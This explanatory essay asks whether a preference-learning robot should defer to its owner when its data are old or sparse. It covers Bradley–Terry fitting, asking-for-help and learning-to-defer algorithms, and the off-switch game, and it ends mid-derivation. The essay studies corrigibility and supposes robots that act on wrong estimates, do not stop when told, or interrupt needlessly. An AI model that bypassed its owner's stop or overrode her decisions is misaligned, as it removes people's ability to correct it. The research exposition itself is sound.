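# Whether a learned model of human preferences should defer to a person when its information is old or sparse

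## What the question asks

A preference model is a learned function that estimates how much a person would value an outcome or an action. Engineers fit it to a record of past choices, and a machine uses it to decide what to do when it has no instructions. Engineers use learning because the function is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which there is no obvious formula for success. Chatbot developers train on people's comparisons of answers for much the same reason. But the record is finite and gets older, so the machine will eventually meet a case that the record barely covers or covers only with old choices. The question is whether the machine should then act on its estimate or leave the decision to a person.

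In an invented case, a household robot tidies the study of a woman who works from home. Soon after she bought it, the robot showed her twelve pairs of pictures of her desk, one with loose papers and one without, and asked which she preferred. She picked the clear desk every time, most recently eight months ago. The papers in the pictures were flyers, envelopes and old printouts, and clearing them meant putting them in the recycling bin. Today the robot finds a new pile of about forty handwritten sheets on the desk, with a few sticky notes on them. The woman is in the next room, on a call.

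### How twelve choices become a prediction

The usual tool for turning choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952; statisticians also use it to rank tennis players from match results. Every option gets a score, r, and the chance that a person prefers option a to option b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

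P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. If the clear desk scores 2 points more than the littered one, it gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), which is about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the owner's actual choices most probable.

With twelve wins out of twelve, this search has no best value to find. A gap of 5 makes the owner's answers more probable than a gap of 4 does, and a gap of 50 makes them more probable still. As Fang and colleagues explain, an option that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. The standard fix is a prior, which here is an assumption, made before seeing any data, that very large gaps are unlikely. Suppose the engineer assumes that the gap follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable gap is then about 1.76, and the model predicts that the owner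 prefers a clear desk with probability 85%. With a standard deviation of 3, the gap is near 3.4 and the prediction is 97%. The owner's twelve answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the standard deviation the engineer chose.

The model still returns 85% for the handwritten pile, even though the robot has never compared handwritten sheets with anything.

The reason is that a practical model computes a score from features of the scene instead of storing a separate score for each desk it has seen. This lets it predict choices between options that nobody has compared. Say the robot uses two features, whether there is loose paper on the desk and whether the paper has handwriting on it. The twelve comparisons determine the weight on loose paper. Handwriting never appeared in them, so its weight stays at zero, where the prior put it, and handwriting has no effect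 on the score. The model therefore scores the pile exactly as it would score flyers. A neural network extrapolates less transparently, but it too will produce a number for any picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a reward model (the name for a preference model used in training) has learned its behaviour away from the labelled data, and that nobody has observed whether that behaviour is right.

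Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training amounts to minimising the average mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, with each kind of comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Given unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the training recovers the true preference probabilities for the kinds of pairs that people compared. Pairs that nobody compared have no weight in that average, so the model could be very wrong about them without any effect on the training loss.

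The 85% figure also doesn't show how little evidence supports it. If the weight on handwriting could plausibly lie up to two standard deviations either side of zero, again with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction for the new pile could be anywhere from 44% to 98%, even before counting doubt about the weight on loose paper. Most reward models do not report such a range. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding one, describes the common practice as a single estimate that overlooks the uncertainty from limited feedback. The robot can't judge its uncertainty from the raw score either. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that using scores for safety gating, which means blocking an action when confidence is low, requires a further calibration step to turn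 them into trustworthy probabilities.

### Three reasons for doubt

The robot has at least two separate reasons to doubt its estimate, and it might have another that its record doesn't show.

Its information is sparse, though what counts as sparse depends more on the case at hand than on the total. Twelve comparisons may be plenty for flyers, but there are none for handwriting. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a real version of this problem. In its example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The demonstrations then mislead the robot about distance from people, even though they are a good guide to keeping away from the laptop. In the paper's method, the robot discards what it inferred about the neglected feature and asks the user to choose between movements that differ in it.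 In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. More data fixes sparseness only if it covers what is missing, so a thousand more pictures of flyers would not help the robot with handwritten notes.

The model's information is also old. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for when a choice was made. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the usual training methods count outdated choices as heavily as fresh ones and treat any change of mind as noise. They propose giving full weight to comparisons from the most recent past time step and multiplying the weight by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for each step further back. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a comparison from eight months ago keeps about 48% of its weight.

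In the desk example, discounting all twelve comparisons as eight months old, while keeping the narrower prior, lowers the predicted probability that she wants flyers cleared from 85% to about 78%. The lower confidence seems right, but the robot still predicts that she wants them cleared, because discounting old answers can't reveal what her new answers would be. Without a prior, reducing all twelve weights equally wouldn't change the prediction. The method helps when the record includes some recent choices, which can then count for more than the old ones. The robot has no recent choices, so only new data would help it.

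A machine that never collects new information about a person's preferences can stay wrong for a long time. *PEARL* (2026) reports a simulation in which three quarters of the users changed their preferences over three rounds and then settled. A "greedy" system, which always acted on its current best prediction, recovered more slowly than one that spent some of those rounds exploring, and by the tenth round its average reward was 3.6 points lower. The experimenters built the changes into the simulation, so the result shows the effect of outdated information if preferences change, but not how often real people's preferences change.

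The owner herself may have no settled view. She may like a clear desk on Fridays and her notes spread out when a deadline is near, or she may be unable to decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave participants the same moral choices more than once and found their answers less stable on the cases they considered difficult. In the first of its two studies, though, average stability fell below 90% for only one of the repeated scenarios. In *Lecture 8* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert adds that preferences depend on context and on how the question is framed, and that in complex matters they can run in a circle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce such a circle. More answers from such a person, even fresh ones, would improve the robot's estimate of how often she picks each option but might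 not settle what it should do with the pile.

These doubts are easy to mix up because they can produce the same number. A prediction of 50% may mean that the robot has never asked, or that it has asked a hundred times and heard fifty answers each way. Statisticians call ignorance that more data would reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, and randomness in the choices themselves *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures them separately: it takes disagreement among several fitted models as the sign of thin data, and disagreement among human raters as the sign of an ambiguous goal. (Raters who disagree with each other are not quite the same thing as one owner who disagrees with herself.)

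Evidence from another field suggests that the distinction matters for what a machine should do next. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes software that reads facial expressions. The software sends ambiguous faces to a person and rejects images unlike anything in its training set, on the ground that a single uncertainty score cannot separate the two groups. It measures ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately, but the two measures overlap a good deal. The ambiguity measure had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among human labellers, and the unfamiliarity measure had one of 0.59.

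Old information fits neither category well. Suppose the owner answered five hundred varied questions consistently two years ago. Several models fitted to those answers would make similar predictions and no rater would disagree, so both measures would be low even if she had changed her mind since.

### What the machine can do, and what the person can do

The robot can respond to the pile in four ways. It can act on its estimate and take the sheets to the recycling bin. It can ask the owner a question and keep the task. For example, it might interrupt her call, hear "leave anything handwritten", and carry on tidying. It can defer, leaving her to decide about the pile when she chooses; in the strongest form of deferring, it hands her control of the whole job. Or it can go to a safe state, which its designers chose in advance as the least dangerous one to wait in. This robot might put down whatever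 it is holding and return to its dock, while a driverless car might park at the roadside. Road-vehicle engineers call such a state a minimal risk condition.

Asking differs from deferring in that a question is useless until someone answers it. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot designed to choose its questions well. If it knows who owns a cup but not where the cup usually goes, it asks only where the cup goes. It asks while the user is teaching it, so the user is there to reply. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only methods in which the learning machine does not have to wait for feedback and the person does not always have to be present. The desk is a harder setting because the robot needs the answer now and the person who has it is busy. Deferring would at least spare her the interruption.

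The choice between the four also depends on what the owner can undo. She can take her notes back out of the bin this afternoon, but not after the rubbish has been collected. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, list irreversibility among five constraints that distinguish physical machines from software agents, and conclude that robots are less able to reverse their errors.

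All four responses depend on what the machine computes. If it is confident in its 97% estimate for handwritten sheets, it will not ask, even if the estimate is wrong. The owner has a separate safeguard, which is that she can interrupt. If she sees the robot carrying her notes, she can tell it to stop, but this protects her only if the robot obeys even when it calculates that it should continue. *Corrigibility* is a machine's disposition to let people correct or stop it, whether or not its own calculations support their decision. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine whose owner may want to switch it off, links that disposition to the machine's uncertainty. A robot that is good at asking may still fail to stop when told, and one that stops reliably could be bad at asking, in which case its owner's protection would depend on her being in the room.

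### The rule under test

The strong rule is to defer whenever the information is old or sparse. For the desk, the information is both, so the robot leaves the pile alone. The rule is simple and errs in favour of the person who owns the papers. But it sets no threshold for "old" or "sparse", and almost any real scene is new in some respect, even if only the height of the pile has changed. It also doesn't account for how much is at stake, doesn't cover an owner who has answered many recent questions inconsistently, and assumes that deferring is harmless.

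Five views compete over what the machine should do:

- It should ask whenever the situation is unfamiliar, because an error there may be one that nobody can repair.
- It should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, comparing the value of information (how much better it expects to do if it learns the answer before acting) with the cost of getting it.
- It should act on its own estimate, because an imperfect estimate is often good enough and a machine that keeps stopping is of little use.
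- People should keep a power to stop it that does not depend on its doubts, because its doubts may be missing exactly when it is wrong.
- It should go to a safe state when it cannot carry on as planned, as robots do, because there may be nobody available to answer a question.

Some of these views are compatible. For example, a person can want an unconditional stop button and still think the robot should mostly get on with the tidying. Where the views conflict, much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact.

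The first question is whether old preference data are wrong. If people's tastes in desks hardly change in eight months, age alone is a poor reason to defer, and half of the strong rule loses its justification. The second is whether a model can detect that its data are sparse. The strong rule requires this, as does any policy of asking in unfamiliar cases or weighing the value of an answer, but a stop button doesn't. The third is whether a person will answer in time and answer well, since a hurried "yes, fine" from someone on a call may be worse than no answer. A stop button similarly depends on somebody noticing what the robot is doing. The last question is whether stopping or doing nothing is safe. The handwritten sheets can stay on the desk until evening with almost no harm to anyone, but a car that stops in a motorway lane because its software is uncertain creates a new hazard.

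## The case for asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar

A machine that cannot ask has to learn from the results of its own actions. This works when it can make up for its errors later. If the robot puts a mug on the wrong shelf, the owner moves the mug and the robot does better the next day. If it recycles the only copy of her notes, it may well learn that this was a mistake, but the notes are gone. The strongest argument for the strong rule is that when some errors are permanent, a machine must not learn by trial and error, so in an unfamiliar case it has to get the answer from somebody who knows.

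Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the most developed mathematical version of this argument in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable error, and object that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that there are none. That assumption lets an algorithm try every behaviour and keep what works, which would be unacceptable for a surgical robot.

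### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why an agent without help or other assumptions can't be guaranteed to do well. The agent has two buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no information about which is which. Pressing an untried button risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward.

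*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments. In the first, action *a* earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, but choosing action *b* even once sends the agent to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. If the agent chooses *a* on its first move with probability *p*, that move sends it to the zero-point state with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the agent must make its first move before it has any data.

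Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone occasionally resets it. They can also change how they measure *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward a better policy would have collected. One common version compares the two only from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that this version counts an agent in Hell as a success, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

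*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how badly exploration can go. It considers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from their current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the true environment offers near-perfect reward forever, every event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. For a capable machine in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities as well. The theorem applies to agents that rule nothing out in advance, so it doesn't cover a robot with good prior knowledge.

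Kosoy observes that a person who can do a task already has the knowledge it requires. Some of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down as a specification for the robot, so it is attractive to have the robot consult the person while it learns.

### An algorithm that asks

In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, an agent acts for T steps. At each step it sees a state, described by n numbers, and chooses an action. It may query a mentor, a person who shows it what they would do in that state. The agent never sees any reward, so queries are its only feedback. In the simplest concrete version there are two possible actions, and each step goes like this:

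1. A default learner proposes an action. It holds a list of candidate policies (rules that assign an action to every state), each with a weight, and picks an action at random according to how much weight supports it.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance from the present state to the nearest of them.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the state is unfamiliar. The agent queries the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state with the answer.
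4. If the distance is ε or less, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps, familiar or not, the agent checks the mentor's choice anyway. Every candidate policy that would have chosen differently drops to about 37% of its weight, before the agent rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Step 2 considers only stored cases with "that same action." Suppose the robot's stored answers are the owner's decisions to clear flyers off her desk. If the default learner proposes recycling the handwritten sheets, the robot asks because the nearest stored case is a pile of flyers, which should be very different. If the learner proposes leaving the sheets, the robot also asks, because the owner has never said to leave anything and so there is no stored case to compare.

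All of this depends on an assumption called *local generalisation*: what the mentor would do in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and π(s) for the mentor's choice in s. Then there is a single constant L such that, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

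If L = 0.5 and two states are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's answer for one state in the other changes the risk by at most one percentage point. The paper's example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the reply is that the spots aren't really similar, and a good description of the state would place them far apart.

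That reply depends heavily on the description. A robot that records only whether there is loose paper on the desk would put the flyers and the notes at distance zero. The formula then requires recycling the notes to be exactly as safe as whatever the owner would do with them. That is false if she would keep them, and the robot would recycle them without asking. The agent needs correct distances, though it doesn't need to know L or the details of the description. Plaut and colleagues liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and say building one remains a major open problem.

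When the assumption does hold, the two halves of the algorithm together limit the extra risk. The default learner limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the distance check limits the damage from each departure to at most L × ε. The product of these two limits is a bound on the total extra risk. With the right threshold, that total shrinks towards zero as T grows.

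The main theorem extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It covers environments in which some errors are permanent, nobody resets the agent, and there may be infinitely many possible states. Both the regret relative to the mentor and the number of queries are *sublinear* in T, meaning they grow more slowly than T and their average per step goes to zero. So in the long run the agent does about as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks. The authors believe this is the first such guarantee for infinite state spaces. The theorem doesn't require the mentor to be good, though, so an agent that matches the mentor might not do very well.

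### Why similarity is not enough

The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class of policies simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had earlier proved that, without this condition, any agent whose number of queries grows sublinearly has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, the largest possible value. Unless the agent keeps asking at a constant rate, it is almost sure, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

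The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is safe varies freely from section to section, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the next. The risk of the wrong action rises gently towards the middle of a section and returns to zero at its edges, so local generalisation holds throughout.

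In an invented example, an agent takes a million steps, with 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1. The queries reach at most 1,000 sections, so the agent guesses on at least 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the risks add up to 450,000 / 40,000 = 11.25, so the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

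This mentor is perverse, and few desk owners have 10,000 unrelated rules about paper. The case still helps the strong rule's supporters, because it shows that a machine can't safely ask less just because each risk looks tiny. But it also raises a problem for them, because if a person's preferences were that irregular, the machine would have to keep asking at a constant rate.

### The price of many dimensions

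Even for a learnable mentor, the number of features in the state makes a large difference. The bounds on regret and on queries both grow as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions. Leaving out the factors that multiply this term, the figures for one dimension and for ten are:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Share of steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
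|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | about 32,000 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| n = 10 | 21/22 ≈ 0.955 | about 534,000 | 53% | 10^22 |

At one step per second, 10^22 steps would take about 300 trillion years.

The missing factors make it worse. The query bound in full is of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + σ⁺ + D^n)

where d measures how complicated the mentor's policy class is, σ⁺ depends on how concentrated the states may be, and D^n stands for the expected n-th power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets. With ten features that each run from 0 to 1, opposite corners are about 3.2 apart, and the tenth power of that is 100,000. If the agent's states spread out that far, the bound is larger than the number of steps for any T that could matter, so it promises nothing about how often a real robot would ask.

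These are upper limits, and a robot whose days resemble each other might stay far below them. Plaut and colleagues say that for large n the bounds are "only barely sublinear". They suggest that the bounds could improve a good deal if the agent started with existing examples, since theirs begins with no data and has to cover the whole space with queries. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for a problem in which every error is recoverable. This sort of learning is generally difficult in high dimensions, so caution about irrecoverable errors is not the main reason the bounds grow so quickly.

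### Older versions of the idea

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the clearest early statement of this case. For each input in a series, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer or a noisy version of it. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

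The simplest such learner asks once about every possible input and memorises the answers. A better one keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far and makes a prediction only when they all agree. In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One of her regulars starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another particular regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, memorising could take 1,024 questions, one for each possible crowd. Listing the possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker reduces this to at most 90.

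Never guessing can require far more questions, though. For one simple family of rules about n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not guess could need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 20 features, that is at most 21 mistakes against about a thousand questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make some mistakes and ask some questions, which relaxes the rule against guessing when a few errors are tolerable. The essay *Reliable prediction* considers applying this kind of learning to human answers, with the system predicting a person's answer where it estimates that it will be reliable and gathering more data otherwise.

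In reinforcement learning, actions can also have permanent consequences. In Kosoy's version, the agent can delegate a single step, deferring to an advisor who acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action under every hypothesis still in play, and otherwise delegates. The advisor must avoid traps and pick the best action at least occasionally, but can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can eventually outperform it. If the agent cares about roughly H steps into the future, its regret grows like H^(3/4) and its delegations like H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these terms are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

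*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a different kind of cautious agent, which assigns a probability to each of a huge set of models of the world. It keeps the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to defer, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

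In "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism," Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause something that has never happened before. For any event, such as recycling a handwritten page, there is a model that matches the real world perfectly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No earlier observation can count against this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, the worst case after the event is zero reward, so the agent avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The designers don't have to know which events are dangerous. However, guarding against everything unprecedented takes a lot of pessimism. If this model starts with a probability of 1%, the agent must consider models that together hold 99.99% of its belief for the theorem to guarantee a 99% chance that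 it won't cause the event. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing this is infeasible except for very simple sets of models.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason for a machine to ask a mentor to choose its action rather than act under the mentor's supervision. A person watching a machine may fail to recognise that a chain of actions leads to disaster, even though that person would never have taken those actions. When the mentor chooses, the machine benefits from the mentor's habit of avoiding trouble, which the mentor may not be able to explain.

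### When answers expire

Under the strong rule, old information is as good a reason to ask as sparse information. The proofs support asking only when information is sparse, because almost all of them assume a mentor who never changes.

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the mentor a "fixed policy". In the 2025 model, the mentor's policy is chosen before the first step, and every later answer comes from it. Li and colleagues likewise fix the target function at the start of a run, and Kosoy's advisor responds only to the current state. On these assumptions, an answer from eight months ago is as good as one from this morning. The 2025 algorithm never discards a stored answer, so the robot could clear a familiar pile of flyers based on a very old reply.

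Cohen and Hutter are the exception. They warn that in a changing environment an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe, and they let the mentor's policy depend on the full history. Their agent still asks less and less, but it also receives a reward at every step, so it can learn of a change in what counts as good without asking. The desk robot has no such signal, since it is still trying to find out what its owner wants.

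Adding the date to the description of the state would make old answers distant, so the robot would ask again, but it would also break the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues. Their bound on the number of queries depends on the greatest distance between states. With time as a coordinate, that distance grows for as long as the robot runs, and the bound soon exceeds the number of steps.

A rough calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how often a learner would have to ask if answers expired. Suppose there are 500 kinds of situation, all of which keep coming up, and an answer stays valid for 10,000 steps. If answers lasted forever, a learner that memorised them would ask 500 questions and then stop. With expiry, it has to renew each answer about once every 10,000 steps, so it keeps asking at about 5% of steps indefinitely. (The figure is 4.8% if situations turn up at random and the learner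 waits for the next occurrence before renewing.) Over a million steps, this comes to nearly 50,000 questions instead of 500.

Whether asking at 5% of steps is tolerable depends on the job. A household robot that makes 20 such decisions a day would ask one question a day and take about 16 months to reach 10,000 steps. A machine that makes 20 decisions a minute would ask one question every minute. The number of kinds of situation matters as much as the expiry date. With 10,000 kinds turning up at random, the machine would ask at about half of all steps. How fast real preferences change has to be settled by separate evidence.

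Constant asking wouldn't remove all the errors either. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a learner whose target can change a little at every step. The drift, Δ, is the largest share of cases whose right answer may change from one step to the next. With steady drift, the paper's best error rates shrink roughly with the square root of Δ, so halving the error requires the target to move about four times more slowly. The paper also describes an older proof by Helmbold and Long that, for some common kinds of rule, no algorithm can push the error below a floor that scales with the square root of Δ, even if it sees the right answer after every step.

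Hanneke and colleagues offer an algorithm that works better than a fixed expiry date. It uses the longest stretch of recent answers that a single rule can still fit with few errors, and ignores anything older. A robot that gets regular feedback could use it to keep the answers that still hold. It wouldn't help at the desk, where all twelve answers agree and none is recent.

### Does the rule ignore what is at stake?

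One objection is that unfamiliar things are often trivial. An oddly shaped mug may be less like anything in the robot's memory than the handwritten notes are, and the strong rule has the robot interrupt its owner about the mug too. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues is open to this objection because its threshold ε depends only on the number of steps and dimensions, so it is the same for junk mail and a manuscript.

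They reply that the agent can't know the stakes, because in the real world nobody observes the probability that an action will end in catastrophe, only whether a catastrophe occurred. They therefore designed the agent to work without seeing rewards at all. Since rewards don't affect what the agent does, the guarantee holds for every possible pattern of stakes at once, as long as local generalisation is true. This means the designers don't have to list which things are valuable.

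I think the handwritten notes show why that reply has some force.

A robot that has never learned anything about handwriting would estimate the stakes from the same features it uses to estimate its owner's preference, so it would conclude that her handwritten notes matter as little as flyers. If it asked only when the stakes looked high, it would not ask about the notes, even though that is where she most needs it to ask.

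The reply is weaker when the machine can assess the stakes without relying on the unfamiliar feature. A robot that has never seen a particular mug can still predict that moving it ten centimetres will be easy to reverse, whatever it looks like. Asking anyway would take up the owner's attention without preventing any harm. A machine can also be cautious about permanent errors and still take value into account. Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes more likely to defer as its estimate of what the mentor might gain by acting rises. To do that, it needs to observe rewards and reason over a vast set of possible worlds, while Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need to do either.

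## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

The owner of a household robot loses a few seconds if it guesses wrong about an unfamiliar mug, but she could lose days of work if it guesses wrong about her handwritten notes. Decision theorists would have the robot ask her only if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the interruption takes from her. To compare the two, the robot has to measure both in the same unit, such as minutes of her time.

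### Putting a price on not answering

A simple version of this idea comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for deciding when a system should refuse to classify an input. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a refusal has a loss of c. If the system's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing has an expected loss of 1 − p, so refusing is better when p is less than 1 − c. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making an error, the machine should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%.

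The rule only requires knowing whether the system's confidence is above a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%. The system acts the same way whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

Whether the desk robot asks or acts can depend on which prior its engineer chose. The robot was 85% confident that the owner wanted the pile cleared under the narrower prior, and 97% confident under the wider one. At a threshold of 90%, the first robot asks and the second recycles the notes, although both have the same twelve answers. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they propose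 a separate threshold for each class. Everything in this section is similarly vulnerable to poor calibration.

Separate thresholds also make sense when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the owner loses 60 minutes if the robot wrongly recycles a sheet, 1 minute if it wrongly leaves one, and half a minute if it asks. Let p be the probability that she wants the sheet cleared. Her expected loss in minutes is 60 × (1 − p) if the robot recycles the sheet, p if it leaves it, and 0.5 if it asks. The robot should therefore leave the sheet when p is below 50%, recycle it when p is above about 99.2%, and ask in between. With these numbers, both the 85% robot and the 97% robot ask, so the choice of prior matters much less once the stakes are taken into account.

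### Counting how good the person is

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for refusing a case, regardless of who handles it afterwards. *Learning to defer* takes into account who that will be. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) credits the method to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and describes it as a generalisation of refusal, in which the system can pass a case to experts who differ in ability and cost.

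Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1[r(x) = 0] + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1[r(x) = 1] ]

Here x is the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The model answers when the function r, called the *rejector*, is 0, and the person answers when it is 1. The loss is ℓ for the model's answer and ℓ_exp for the person's. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so exactly one of the two losses applies to each case. E averages over all the cases the system might receive.

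In the simplest version, an error by either the model or the person carries a penalty of 1. The designer can add a penalty for taking the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the general penalty for deferring as α × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where β is the fixed penalty for consulting the person. If the penalty for deferring is a constant c however the person answers, the problem reduces to Chow's.

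With equal costs for errors and no charge for time, the best policy is to defer when

P(the person is right about x) ≥ P(the model's best guess about x is right)

A model that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption may keep a case it is unsure about and hand over one it is more sure about. It should keep a case it is 60% sure of if the person gets such cases right 55% of the time, but hand over a case it is 90% sure of if the person would be right 98% of the time. Subtracting 5 percentage points from the person's accuracy to account for her time wouldn't change either decision.

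Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the rejector together. They describe a population with two groups, where the person is perfect on the larger group and the model can only draw straight boundaries. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither well. Joint training fits the classifier to the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the person. This makes the system more accurate while the person is available, but the classifier may be very poor on the cases it learned to leave to them.

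The owner is usually the best authority on what she wants, so whether to ask her depends mostly on how much the question would disturb her. But her answers are less reliable when she is hurried, which lowers the confidence the robot needs to act without asking. If her answers during a call are right 92% of the time and interrupting her is a tenth as bad as an error, the robot should ask only when its own confidence is 82% or lower. The robot that is 85% confident would then recycle the notes without asking.

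The machine's record of the person can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's chance of being right depend on the time, so the same scan might go to the radiologist at the start of her shift but stay with the model a few hours later. According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), the deferral policy may also affect her accuracy, because it can fill her day with cases of a single class.

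In learning to defer, the model hands the decision itself to a person in some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes this as an allocation of authority, in which the person alone decides the deferred cases and the model alone decides the rest. The off-switch game is between deferring and asking, since the robot proposes an action and the person can veto it.

### The off-switch game

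Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her is U. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can tell her what it plans and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which has value 0. The payoffs are the same for both of them, because the robot's goal is her benefit:

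| Robot's move | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. If the robot waits, the payoff is U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Averaged over everything the robot thinks possible, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching off before knowing U, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

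Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

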